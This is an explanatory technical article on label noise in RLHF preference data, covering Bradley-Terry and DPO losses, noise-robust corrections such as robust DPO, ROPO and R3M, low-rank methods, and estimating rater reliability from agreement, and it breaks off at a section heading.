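# Label noise in preference data, and whether low-rank structure can separate it from the intended signal

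## How comparisons become a training signal, and what can be wrong with them

To create preference data, a person or an AI judge reads a prompt and two responses from a language model and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to steer a model toward qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a good tone. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Label noise loosely means anything that makes the marked choice differ from the one the data's collectors wanted to record. Some researchers hope to remove it with low-rank methods, which keep the few strongest patterns in a table of numbers and discard the rest. Whether this can work depends on what the noise consists of.

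### From one pair to a loss

Suppose the collectors of a preference dataset want accuracy above all and tell the raters so. The raters compare two responses to the prompt "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" Response A is the single line "On 9 November 1989." Response B has a heading, five bullet points and two hundred words of background. It gives the right date for the fall but puts the start of construction in 1962, a year late. Accuracy is the intended signal, so A should win, but the dataset records B as the preferred response.

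The rater may have given more information than which response was better. Lambert's lecture on how laboratories collect comparisons, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale from the early Claude models that makes the rater favor one response. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response. A slight preference for B and a strong one become the same preference pair, and on the eight-point scale so does the choice of B by a rater who had no preference.

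The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(B beats A | x) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons identify only the gaps between rewards.

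A reward model is a network that estimates r. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. They then adjust its parameters, φ, to make this loss small:

L_R = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ].

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. In the example, y_w is B. If the model scores A one point higher than B, the loss on this pair is 1.31, and its slope, which sets how strongly the next training step pushes the model toward B, is 0.73. If the model already scored B one point higher, the slope would be 0.27. A wrong label therefore pushes the model most strongly when the model had ranked the two responses correctly.

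In the classic procedure, a second stage trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The second stage has a known best solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

In this formula π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

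r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss, with θ for the parameters of the language model in training:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ].

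On the Berlin Wall pair, a DPO step raises the probability of B and lowers that of A. DPO, too, gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label. Neither loss accounts for the possibility that the label is wrong, though corrected versions do.

### Five ways to get the same label

The simplest explanation for B's win is that the rater preferred A but clicked the wrong button. If this happens with a fixed probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains, the error is a random flip and ε is the flip rate. A response that raters never prefer then still wins a fraction ε of its comparisons on average.

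The rater may also have seen little difference between the two. If A's reward is only 0.2 higher, B wins 45% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, even when nobody makes a mistake. Simulations model this variation separately from labeling errors. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the simulated rater first draws a label with a probability that depends on the reward gap, and a separate step then flips that label at a fixed rate. The distinction matters in training because a flipped label calls for an update in the opposite direction, while a tie calls for almost none. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied.

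A rater may also judge the same pair differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days with their earlier answers hidden. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Near-ties between the options could explain this inconsistency at least as well as changes in the raters. A rater may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a term from survey research, "non-attitude", for an answer that someone gives only because one is required.

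*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) modifies the Bradley-Terry formula by writing the reward as r(x, y | s), where s is the rater's state (mood, attention, strain), and averaging the resulting probabilities over states. States that vary independently around a stable preference act like extra label noise, which averages out as labels accumulate. But if a whole team works tired and rewards whatever looks thorough, the more thorough-looking response will keep winning however many labels are collected. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, and the size of the effect is unknown.

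Raters can also really disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean informative might choose the same response every time and pass any consistency check. Clearer instructions could correct a misreading like that but would not resolve a difference in values.

Pooling raters who disagree can produce a reward model that ranks responses differently from the raters' average reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B by a reward gap of 2 and 40% prefer A by a gap of 5. The average gap favours A by 0.8, but B wins 53% of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model that fits those comparisons ranks B first.

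Finally, the rater may want accuracy but skim both responses and take the heading and bullets as a sign of care. Formatting is then a spurious correlate, meaning that it predicts the label but isn't part of the intended signal. Cho and colleagues name length and confident wording as such cues. Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the collectors wanted, which the label does not record. The data are the same whether a rater enjoys detail or is misled by it.

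One label cannot tell these cases apart. Further labels can tell some of them apart:

| Why B won | Same rater, asked again | Other raters | Many more pairs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | Almost always A | Almost always A | A wins, except for a share ε |
| Near-tie | Either | Either | The model learns a small gap |
| Unstable rater | Depends on the rater's state | Varies, unless raters share conditions | Fades only if the states do not lean one way |
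| Real disagreement | B | Split, each rater steady | A blend that depends on who the raters are |
| Spurious correlate | B | Mostly B | The model learns the cue more firmly |

Repeat labels, a standard quality check, don't catch the problem in the bottom row, because a shared habit produces consistent labels. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, separate systematic from random variation among annotators on the ground that a model can learn the systematic part. This helps with modeling disagreement, but a model learns spurious correlates just as readily. Many datasets also lack the information needed for the middle columns. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, rater identities are only sometimes available, and direct measures of a rater's state usually are not.

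### Rank, in twelve numbers

Low-rank methods start from a table. Suppose three numbers describe each response: its length, its formatting and its accuracy. Subtract the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's, and each preference pair becomes a row, its difference vector. Here are four invented pairs, the Berlin Wall pair first:

| Pair | Length | Formatting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
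| 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | −1 |

Formatting is always half of length, so the middle column adds nothing new. Two directions reproduce the table exactly, and its rank is 2.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such directions in any table X by writing it as a sum of layers, X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … In each layer, v is a direction among the columns, u lists how much of that direction each row contains, and the singular value s is the layer's size. Both u and v have length one. In this table, the largest layer has s₁ = 8.94 and v₁ = (0.89, 0.45, 0), which combines length and formatting. The next has s₂ = 2 and v₂ = (0, 0, 1), which is accuracy alone. The third singular value is zero. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the first k layers add up to the closest table of rank k in squared error. Small measurement errors would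 lift the third value slightly above zero, which is why real tables are at best approximately low rank. This suggests cleaning data by deleting the smallest singular values, which *Numerical Linear Algebra* (2024) describes as a way to remove noise from images.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an SVD after subtracting each column's mean. The variance along each direction is the squared singular value divided by one less than the number of rows. The columns above already average zero, so PCA gives the same directions as the SVD, and 95% of the variance lies along length and formatting.

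Cleaning this table by keeping only its first component sets the accuracy column to zero in every row. PCA removes noise only if the signal of interest lies along the directions of largest variance, an assumption that *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) states explicitly. Here the intended signal lies along the direction with less variance. Which direction has more variance also depends on the units. If accuracy were measured on a scale ten times finer, its singular value would become 20, and it would be the first component.

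Unlike PCA, a factor model assumes that each row arose as x = Lf + u, where f holds a few hidden factors, L holds the loadings (how strongly each column responds to each factor), and u is leftover noise. PCA can be computed on any table, even one for which this assumption is false. The two nearly agree when a few factors affect most columns and the noise has no strong direction of its own. *Principal component analysis for big data* (2018) proves this only as the number of columns grows without limit.

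### Two tables that share a vocabulary

The table above is a small difference matrix. Real ones have a row for every preference pair and a column for every internal feature of a language model. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one from about 550,000 pairs, with thousands of columns. Anyone with a preference dataset can build such a matrix, because it requires no information about the raters.

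Reversing a label only changes the sign of that pair's row in the table. If we reverse the labels of pairs 3 and 4 above, all four chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, but the singular values and the directions v₁ and v₂ stay the same. If we subtract the column means from this new table before computing the singular value decomposition, as PCA does, the length direction disappears because the mean contains the consistent preference for length.

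Luo and colleagues give a derivation in which the reward direction that best fits the labels is approximately a principal component, but the derivation has a sign problem. It approximates 1 − σ(z) for small z as ½ + cz, where the correct value of c is −¼. With a negative c, the final equation requires a direction with negative variance, which is impossible. They call the relationship approximate and warn that the signs of PCA directions are arbitrary. Evidence that PCA is useful here therefore has to come from experiments.

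The rater matrix P has a row for each rater and a column for each response, and its entries are rewards. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that P = WR, where R contains every response's scores on a few shared criteria and W contains the weight each rater gives to each criterion. Suppose the criteria are accuracy and detail, and response A scores 3 and 0 while response B scores 2 and 3. A rater with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 values A at 2.7 and B at 2.1, and so prefers A. A rater with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 values them at 1.5 and 2.5, and so prefers B. These rewards are not observed directly, so the method estimates them from a few comparisons per rater, using data from similar raters to fill the gaps. A low-rank matrix is a reasonable model if differences in taste depend on a few hidden factors. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024)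 adopts this as a modelling assumption, with some empirical motivation.

Evidence about one table does not carry over to the other. A thousand raters with identical tastes produce a rater matrix of rank 1, however many ways their responses differ. The one exact link is in the opposite direction and requires every rater's reward to be a weighted sum of the same features. The raters' reward gaps then cannot have a higher rank than the difference matrix. This limit is of little help when the difference matrix is only approximately low-rank. In the twelve-number table, accuracy accounts for 5% of the variance but could still be the only thing raters disagree about.

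### What would count as separation

Keeping only the top k directions of a table may leave data that tracks the intended signal better than the full data did. To test this, one can fit one model to the full table and another to the top k directions, then compare them on pairs whose right answer was established without the raters, such as pairs about the year in which construction of the Wall began. Held-out labels from the same raters cannot be used for this test, since a model that has learned the raters' preference for bullet points scores well on them. Finding that the table has low rank also does not show that the top directions hold the intended signal. *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (2017) shows that large tables are often close to low rank under quite general assumptions about how their entries arise.

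For the smaller model to do better, the intended signal must lie in a few directions, and those directions must be large. The factor theory in *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning* (2020) requires the low-rank part to be much larger than the remainder and to spread across many entries of the table. Accuracy in the twelve-number table is too small to meet the first requirement, and a quality that decides only a handful of pairs is not spread widely enough to meet the second.

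Low-rank structure can separate noise from the intended signal only if the noise is spread over many directions, with too little in any one to be mistaken for signal. Random label flips are the most likely to meet this condition, because they don't depend on what the pair contains. It is less clear whether noise from near-ties does, because near-ties are concentrated in pairs with similar responses.

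Unwanted regularities also have to stay out of the leading directions. *Fixed-order PCA* (2026) has to assume that the noise contains no factor-like structure, since any such structure would count as additional factors. A preference for length that runs through half a dataset would violate this assumption. Researchers can look for such patterns by correlating each leading direction with length, heading counts and confident wording, then testing whether the direction still predicts the independently established answers among pairs whose two responses are equally long.

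## Theory: correcting a training loss for random label errors

Random flips are the easiest kind of label noise to analyze, because a single number, the flip rate ε, describes them. Suppose raters who never slipped would prefer response A to response B with probability p. A becomes the recorded winner if a rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does. The recorded probability is therefore

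p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

As long as ε is below one half, p̃ is above 50% exactly when p is, so label errors preserve the order of the two responses but shrink the reward gap (the log-odds) between them. With ε = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. In DPO with β = 1, clean labels would multiply the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by 9, while the noisy labels multiply it by 2.8.

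The flips also shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.12, while a gap of 5 becomes 1.36, because no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons and the recorded gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Flipped data therefore no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, then A leads C by 4.39, but the recorded gaps are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, which no three scores can produce because the first two gaps don't add up to the third.

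Label errors can even reverse the ranking of A and B if they affect one side more than the other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and errors turn 30% of A's wins into wins for B but never the reverse. A then wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. At this error rate, any true preference for A between 50% and 71% is reversed, and collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking more certain.

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that one-sided and symmetric noise are equivalent in preference data, because swapping the positions of the two responses swaps the label. This holds when the errors depend on which response comes first. Suppose response A should win 60% of the time, and raters misclick 30% of the time when the first response should win but never otherwise. A then wins 42% of the time when it comes first and 72% when it comes second. If each order is used half the time, A wins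 57% overall, the same as with random flips at a rate of 0.15. But if raters misclick only when the shorter response should win, or the one without bullet points, shuffling positions doesn't make the noise symmetric.

### Two ways to use a known flip rate

Let h be the model's reward for the recorded winner minus its reward for the recorded loser. In DPO, h is the expression inside σ. The plain loss on a pair is ℓ(h) = −log σ(h), and flipping the label replaces h with −h.

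The oldest correction is label smoothing, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trace to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. Mitchell's name for it was conservative DPO:

ℓ_smooth(h) = (1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h).

On a single pair, this loss is lowest where σ(h) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, training widens the gap up to 1.39 and narrows it beyond that, whereas the plain loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Smoothing therefore limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the flips. With plenty of labels, it makes the shrinkage worse, because the fitted probability becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p̃, which is the flip formula applied a second time. The true probability of 0.9, recorded as 0.74, is fitted as 0.64, and the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 to 0.59.

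Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose instead, subtracts where smoothing adds:

ℓ_robust(h) = [ (1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Its average over random flips equals the plain loss on the clean label. To see this, let h be the gap in favor of the response that would have won without a slip. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the loss is ℓ_robust(h). With probability ε it becomes ℓ_robust(−h). The average, multiplied by 1 − 2ε, is

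(1 − ε)[ (1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h) ] + ε[ (1 − ε)ℓ(−h) − εℓ(h) ] = [ (1 − ε)² − ε² ]ℓ(h).

The ℓ(−h) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so the average is ℓ(h).

The correction also widens the spread of the loss around that average. With ε = 0.2 and h = 1, an intact label gives a loss of −0.02 and a flipped one gives 1.65. These average to 0.31, the clean value, but the average over a small sample can be far from it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows by the square of that factor, which is 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 when 40% are. This version of the bound applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and it requires a reference model whose responses cover those features well.

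The correction can fail for large networks because the proof averages over all possible random label errors, while a dataset contains only one draw of them. On a pair with a single label, ℓ_robust falls without limit as h grows, because the subtracted term grows roughly like εh. A network flexible enough to memorize its training labels, including the flipped ones, can therefore make the loss arbitrarily negative. The theory excludes this by bounding the size of the parameters. In practice, short training runs presumably prevent it.

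The flip rate can also enter through the prediction. Treat σ(h) as the model's estimate of the clean preference, work out what flips would do to it, and compare the result with the labels:

ℓ_flip(h) = −log[ (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h) ].

With enough labels, the best fit makes the bracket equal to p̃, which makes σ(h) equal to p. In the example, this recovers the true 0.9 from the recorded 0.74. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside as biased because its average over flips doesn't equal the clean loss. It is biased in that sense, but its minimum still gives the true p when ε is correct.

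In July 2026 the same loss returned under another name. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work out how flips distort the best-fitting reward gap, invert that relation, and arrive at

−log[ (e^h + a) / (e^h + 1) ], with a = ε / (1 − ε).

This differs from ℓ_flip only by the constant log(1 − ε), so the two train identically.

Robust DPO and ℓ_flip are designed to reach the same solution, but they give very different weights to a label to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows the weight with which one pair pushes h upward when ε = 0.2.

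| Loss | Model strongly disagrees with the label (h = −4) | Model undecided (h = 0) | Model strongly agrees (h = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| ℓ_flip | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Under ℓ_flip, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect, because a flip is the more likely explanation. This helps once the model is mostly right, but if the model is confidently wrong, correct labels lose their influence too. Robust DPO gives a contradicting label more weight than plain DPO does, and relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

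Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the flip rate a, and they treat it as a setting to tune. They also prove that setting it too high does no harm, assuming the true preference in every pair is certain (p = 1). The correct probability is then always 100%, and an overestimated flip rate still pushes the model there. The result fails when preferences are graded. Suppose raters make no errors and split 60 to 40, and an engineer sets the flip rate to 0.4 to be safe. The fitted probability becomes (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 1, so the model no longer reflects the disagreement of the other 40%.

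### Losses that need no flip rate

ROPO uses a loss that doesn't require knowing the flip rate ε. Its main term is σ(−h), the model's probability that the response the label rejected is the preferred one. Since σ(h) and σ(−h) add up to one, random flips change the average of this term to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−h). For any ε below one half, this has the same minimizer as the term without flips.

Minimizing this loss preserves which response is preferred, but not how strongly. Liang and colleagues prove that at the optimum every preference above 50% becomes 100%, so a 60% preference and a 99% preference end up the same. They add some of the plain DPO loss, partly because less extreme preferences at the optimum might keep the model from discriminating against minorities. In their main experiments, the DPO loss has one fourteenth the weight of the other loss.

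Between rounds of training, ROPO also discards a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues recommend discarding 20%. To avoid losing the prompts in those pairs, the model writes new responses to them. ROPO pairs each new response, as the loser, with each of the two original responses and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) also trims the data, choosing the reward and the (1 − ε) share of the pairs that together give the highest likelihood, but it again requires ε as an input.

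Filtering works only if flipped pairs have higher losses than clean ones, and under the plain DPO loss, small errors in the model's probabilities can break this condition. Liang and colleagues calculate that, with 30% of labels flipped and a true preference of 60%, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than a clean one. For the loss σ(−h), the tolerance is 50 points, but the optimum is always 0 or 1, so being within 50 points of it only means that the model already ranks both pairs correctly.

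Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reweights pairs continuously instead of dropping them. Its loss is

−β′ log( average of exp( log σ(h) / β′ ) ),

which multiplies each pair's usual influence by a weight proportional to σ(h)^(1/β′). In their toy example, one pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. With β′ = 0.1 the weights come out at about 2 and 0.

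The name refers to distributionally robust optimization, which normally means training against the worst reweighting of the data within some distance of the original. Wu and colleagues' formula uses the best case, the reweighting that makes the labels most likely, although they describe their method as worst-case. A worst-case version would have put its weight on the flipped pair. The optimistic choice seems the sensible one for label noise. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) is pessimistic in the more usual sense. It trains the language model to match a reward model's scores and hedges over several plausible reward models, but those scores usually come from the same kind of labels.

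At its default setting of β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average σ(h). Over a whole dataset, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the average σ(−h), so Dr. DPO has the same optimum as ROPO's noise-tolerant term and also turns a 60% preference into certainty. Larger values of β′ exaggerate preferences less. At β′ = 2, the fitted gap is twice the recorded one, which takes 1.05 to 2.09, close to the true 2.20. But the same setting would also double the gaps in clean data, from 2.20 to 4.39. Choosing β′ therefore still requires knowing roughly how noisy the labels are, even though Dr. DPO doesn't use an explicit flip rate.

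### Errors that differ from pair to pair

A single flip rate is hard to believe in, since long or technical responses are surely easier to misjudge. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own correction. Their method, R3M, models the probability of the recorded label as σ(h + δ), with a separate δ for each pair, and charges a penalty of λ|δ| for using it. A positive δ can account for the win of a low-scoring response without raising that response's score. For a given h the best choice is

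δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − h, 0 ).

With λ = 0.8, only pairs that the model ranks against the label by more than 1.39 receive a correction. Substituting δ back into the loss shows that the method caps each pair's gradient weight, normally σ(−h), at λ.

R3M assumes that corrupted labels are rare. Unlike the random-flip methods, it allows an attacker to choose the corruptions, up to a fixed size. But its error bound includes the fraction of pairs that are corrupted, so the bound goes to zero only if that fraction does. If raters flip 20% of labels regardless of the dataset's size, collecting more data doesn't shrink that term.

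The theorem also sets λ = 1/n, for n pairs, in a formula that averages the likelihood over pairs but sums the penalties. At that value, a nonzero δ never improves the likelihood term by more than the penalty it adds, so every δ is zero and the method reduces to ordinary fitting. Read literally, the theorem shows that ordinary fitting is robust to a few bounded corruptions, and it gives no evidence that the corrections help.

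*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., December 2025) instead predicts the flip rate from the pair's contents. Its method, FA-DPO, uses ℓ_flip with a different ε for each pair. A small logistic regression computes ε from the responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the language model, and their implied rewards, using the average and the absolute difference of each across the two responses. After a warm-up that uses the partly trained language model to fit the regression, training alternates between the two.

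Those features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. Xu and colleagues intend this, because the order of a corrupted pair is arbitrary. FA-DPO can therefore fit a higher rate of rater error for long pairs, but the rate for any given pair has to be the same whichever response is better. This excludes the one-sided flips that turned 60% into 42%.

When the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, FA-DPO trains the model to prefer the response labeled as worse. Xu and colleagues count this as self-correction, but it can't be confirmed from the labels, because different flip rates and true preferences can produce the same label probabilities. For example, a true preference probability of 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2 gives a recorded preference probability of 0.74, and so does a true probability of 0.1 with a flip rate of 0.8.

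Each of the two guarantees for FA-DPO also assumes the other's conclusion. One theorem shows that the language model reaches the clean optimum if the flip rates are right, and the other shows that the regression converges to the right flip rates if the language model's preferences are right. Neither shows that training the model and the regression together from inaccurate initial estimates will reach the clean optimum or the right flip rates.

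### Why single labels do not reveal the flip rate

Every method so far needs a flip rate or a setting that stands in for one, but preference data with one label per pair provide very little information about that rate. Suppose one kind of response wins 74% of the time across many similar pairs. Each row below fits that figure equally well.

| Flip rate | True preference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
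| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.26 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

The top row describes careful raters judging fairly close responses, while the bottom row describes careless raters judging responses whose order is never in doubt. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate by cross-validation, but the held-out labels contain the same kind of flips, and all four rows predict those labels equally well. Cross-validation may still find a flip rate that trains a better model, because these losses also affect overfitting, but that rate does not measure how often raters make mistakes.

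*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes generalization with uncorrected losses, where the same ambiguity arises. It considers two kinds of noise. In mislabeled data, each label flips with probability ε. In uncertain data, the better response wins with probability σ(gap/ω), so a larger ω brings the choice closer to a coin toss. For a gap of 2.20, the better response wins 75% of the time in uncertain data with ω = 2, nearly the same as the 74% in mislabeled data with ε = 20%.

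In their idealized setting, the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, with opposite preferences in each, and training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and well separated, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until ε comes close to one half. If they are loose, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for robust DPO. Im and Li then convert each ω into an equivalent flip rate and show that the same results hold, up to terms that are negligible in large models. The kind of noise therefore barely matters for ranking accuracy, but it matters a great deal for the size of the gaps, because a corrected loss should widen a gap that flips have shrunk and leave a real near-tie alone.

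They also expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary between pairs, with the average rate in place of ε. This looks too optimistic in general, because an average of 30% could mean 60% in one half of the data and 0% in the other, and most labels in the first half would then be wrong.

Outside information can narrow down the flip rate ε. If ε is the same for every pair, no kind of response can win more than 1 − ε of its recorded comparisons, so a 95% win rate anywhere in the data limits ε to at most 5%. But the rate may vary, since raters who never mislabel obvious pairs may mislabel difficult ones. Comparisons among three responses can also help estimate ε. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the best and worst responses should equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Recorded gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34 violate this, and a flip rate of 0.2 would explain the mismatch. However,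 this method requires many comparisons among the same three responses, and real preferences that don't follow the logistic formula could produce a similar mismatch. Including pairs with known answers in the data measures the error rate directly, at least for pairs of that kind.

### Errors that leave the labels consistent

Suppose raters make no random errors on the Berlin Wall pair. They value the short answer's accuracy at 1, but habitually give the long answer a bonus of 2 for its headings and bullet points. The inaccurate answer then leads by 1 and wins 73% of its comparisons. If raters do this across the whole dataset, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly with a reward equal to accuracy plus formatting, so there is no misfit that a correction could use to detect the bias.

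Applying a correction anyway makes things worse. Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 raises the 73% to 89% and increases the inaccurate answer's lead from 1 to 2.04. Filtering also does harm. Once the model has learned to favor formatting over accuracy, the pairs with the highest loss are those in which the rater chose accuracy, so filtering removes these pairs first.

Several of these papers nevertheless give bias as a reason for their work. Wang and colleagues list social bias among the causes of noisy labels, and Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias. But Wang and colleagues' formula corrects for a bias only if it reverses labels as evenly as accidental mistakes would, and R3M corrects for one only if it affects few pairs. A preference for length that half the raters share meets neither condition.

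Such a preference might still be detectable if the other half of the raters don't share it. The losses above can't use differences between raters because they treat every label as equally reliable. *RE-PO* criticizes this assumption because annotators vary in expertise and effort. The alternative is to estimate a separate error rate for each rater from how often that rater agrees with the others.

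## Theory: estimating rater reliability from agreement

If several raters label the same pairs and make mistakes independently of one another, we can work out each rater's error rate from how often the raters agree. The usual method is to compare each rater's labels with an answer key, but preference datasets rarely have one.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. They used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each rater's error rates. In the common form that Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) describe in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, the first guess at the answers is the majority vote. EM compares each rater with that guess to estimate error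 rates, uses those rates to improve the guess by giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats. Each round makes the recorded labels more probable under the model, but the process can stop at a local maximum rather than the best solution overall, so the starting guess matters.

### Three error rates from three agreement rates

Code a label as +1 if the rater prefers the first response and −1 if the rater prefers the second. Each label is then the right answer multiplied by a slip, which is −1 with probability ε and +1 otherwise. If we multiply two raters' labels on the same pair, the right answer cancels, since its square is always 1. Only the two slips remain. The average slip is 1 − 2ε, and for independent slips the average of the product is the product of the averages:

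average of (label₁ × label₂) = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

The left side requires no answer key. It is twice the agreement rate minus one.

Suppose three raters have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so that 1 − 2ε, their reliability, is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Raters 1 and 2 will agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. To recover rater 1's reliability from these, multiply the two products that involve rater 1 and divide by the one that doesn't:

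0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 = 0.8².

This recovers the error rate of 0.1, and the same calculation works for the other two raters. Bonald and Combes (2016) build their estimator on this formula in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*.

If we arrange the products in a table with a row and a column for each rater, every entry off the diagonal is the product of two numbers from the list (0.8, 0.6, 0.4). Parisi and colleagues prove that those entries match a table of rank one. The diagonal doesn't fit because raters always agree with themselves. This is a factor model with one hidden factor, the right answer, and the reliabilities are its loadings. The table is different from both the difference matrix and the rater matrix. Its rank is the number of shared sources of agreement among raters, and it doesn't measure how many qualities the responses differ in.

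Two raters are not enough to determine each rater's reliability, since a product of 0.48 could be 0.8 × 0.6 or 0.96 × 0.5. Reversing the sign of every reliability leaves the products unchanged, so we also have to assume that the raters are right more often than wrong on average. Bonald and Combes prove that this assumption and three raters whose accuracy differs from chance are enough. They also assume that the two answers are equally common, which we can ensure by shuffling the order of the responses. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) extends the calculation to raters who make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

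The formula needs many shared labels because it divides by a small, uncertain number. If all three raters label the same 100 pairs, the standard error of rater 1's estimated error rate is about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Ten thousand pairs would reduce it to 0.8 points. Bonald and Combes show that halving every reliability multiplies the required number of pairs by roughly 16, and that the number also grows with the inverse square of the share of pairs each rater labels, since only pairs with two labels count. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014), which computes confidence intervals from groups of three raters, therefore recommends a few groups with many tasks in common over many groups with a moderate number in common.

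Given the error rates, the best guess at the right answer is a vote in which a rater with error rate ε has weight log((1 − ε)/ε). The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If rater 1 disagrees with the other two, the two sides have almost equal weight, and the majority is right only 51% of the time. If all three agree, they are right 99% of the time, but a plain majority vote would treat both results as equally certain.

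### Raters who compare

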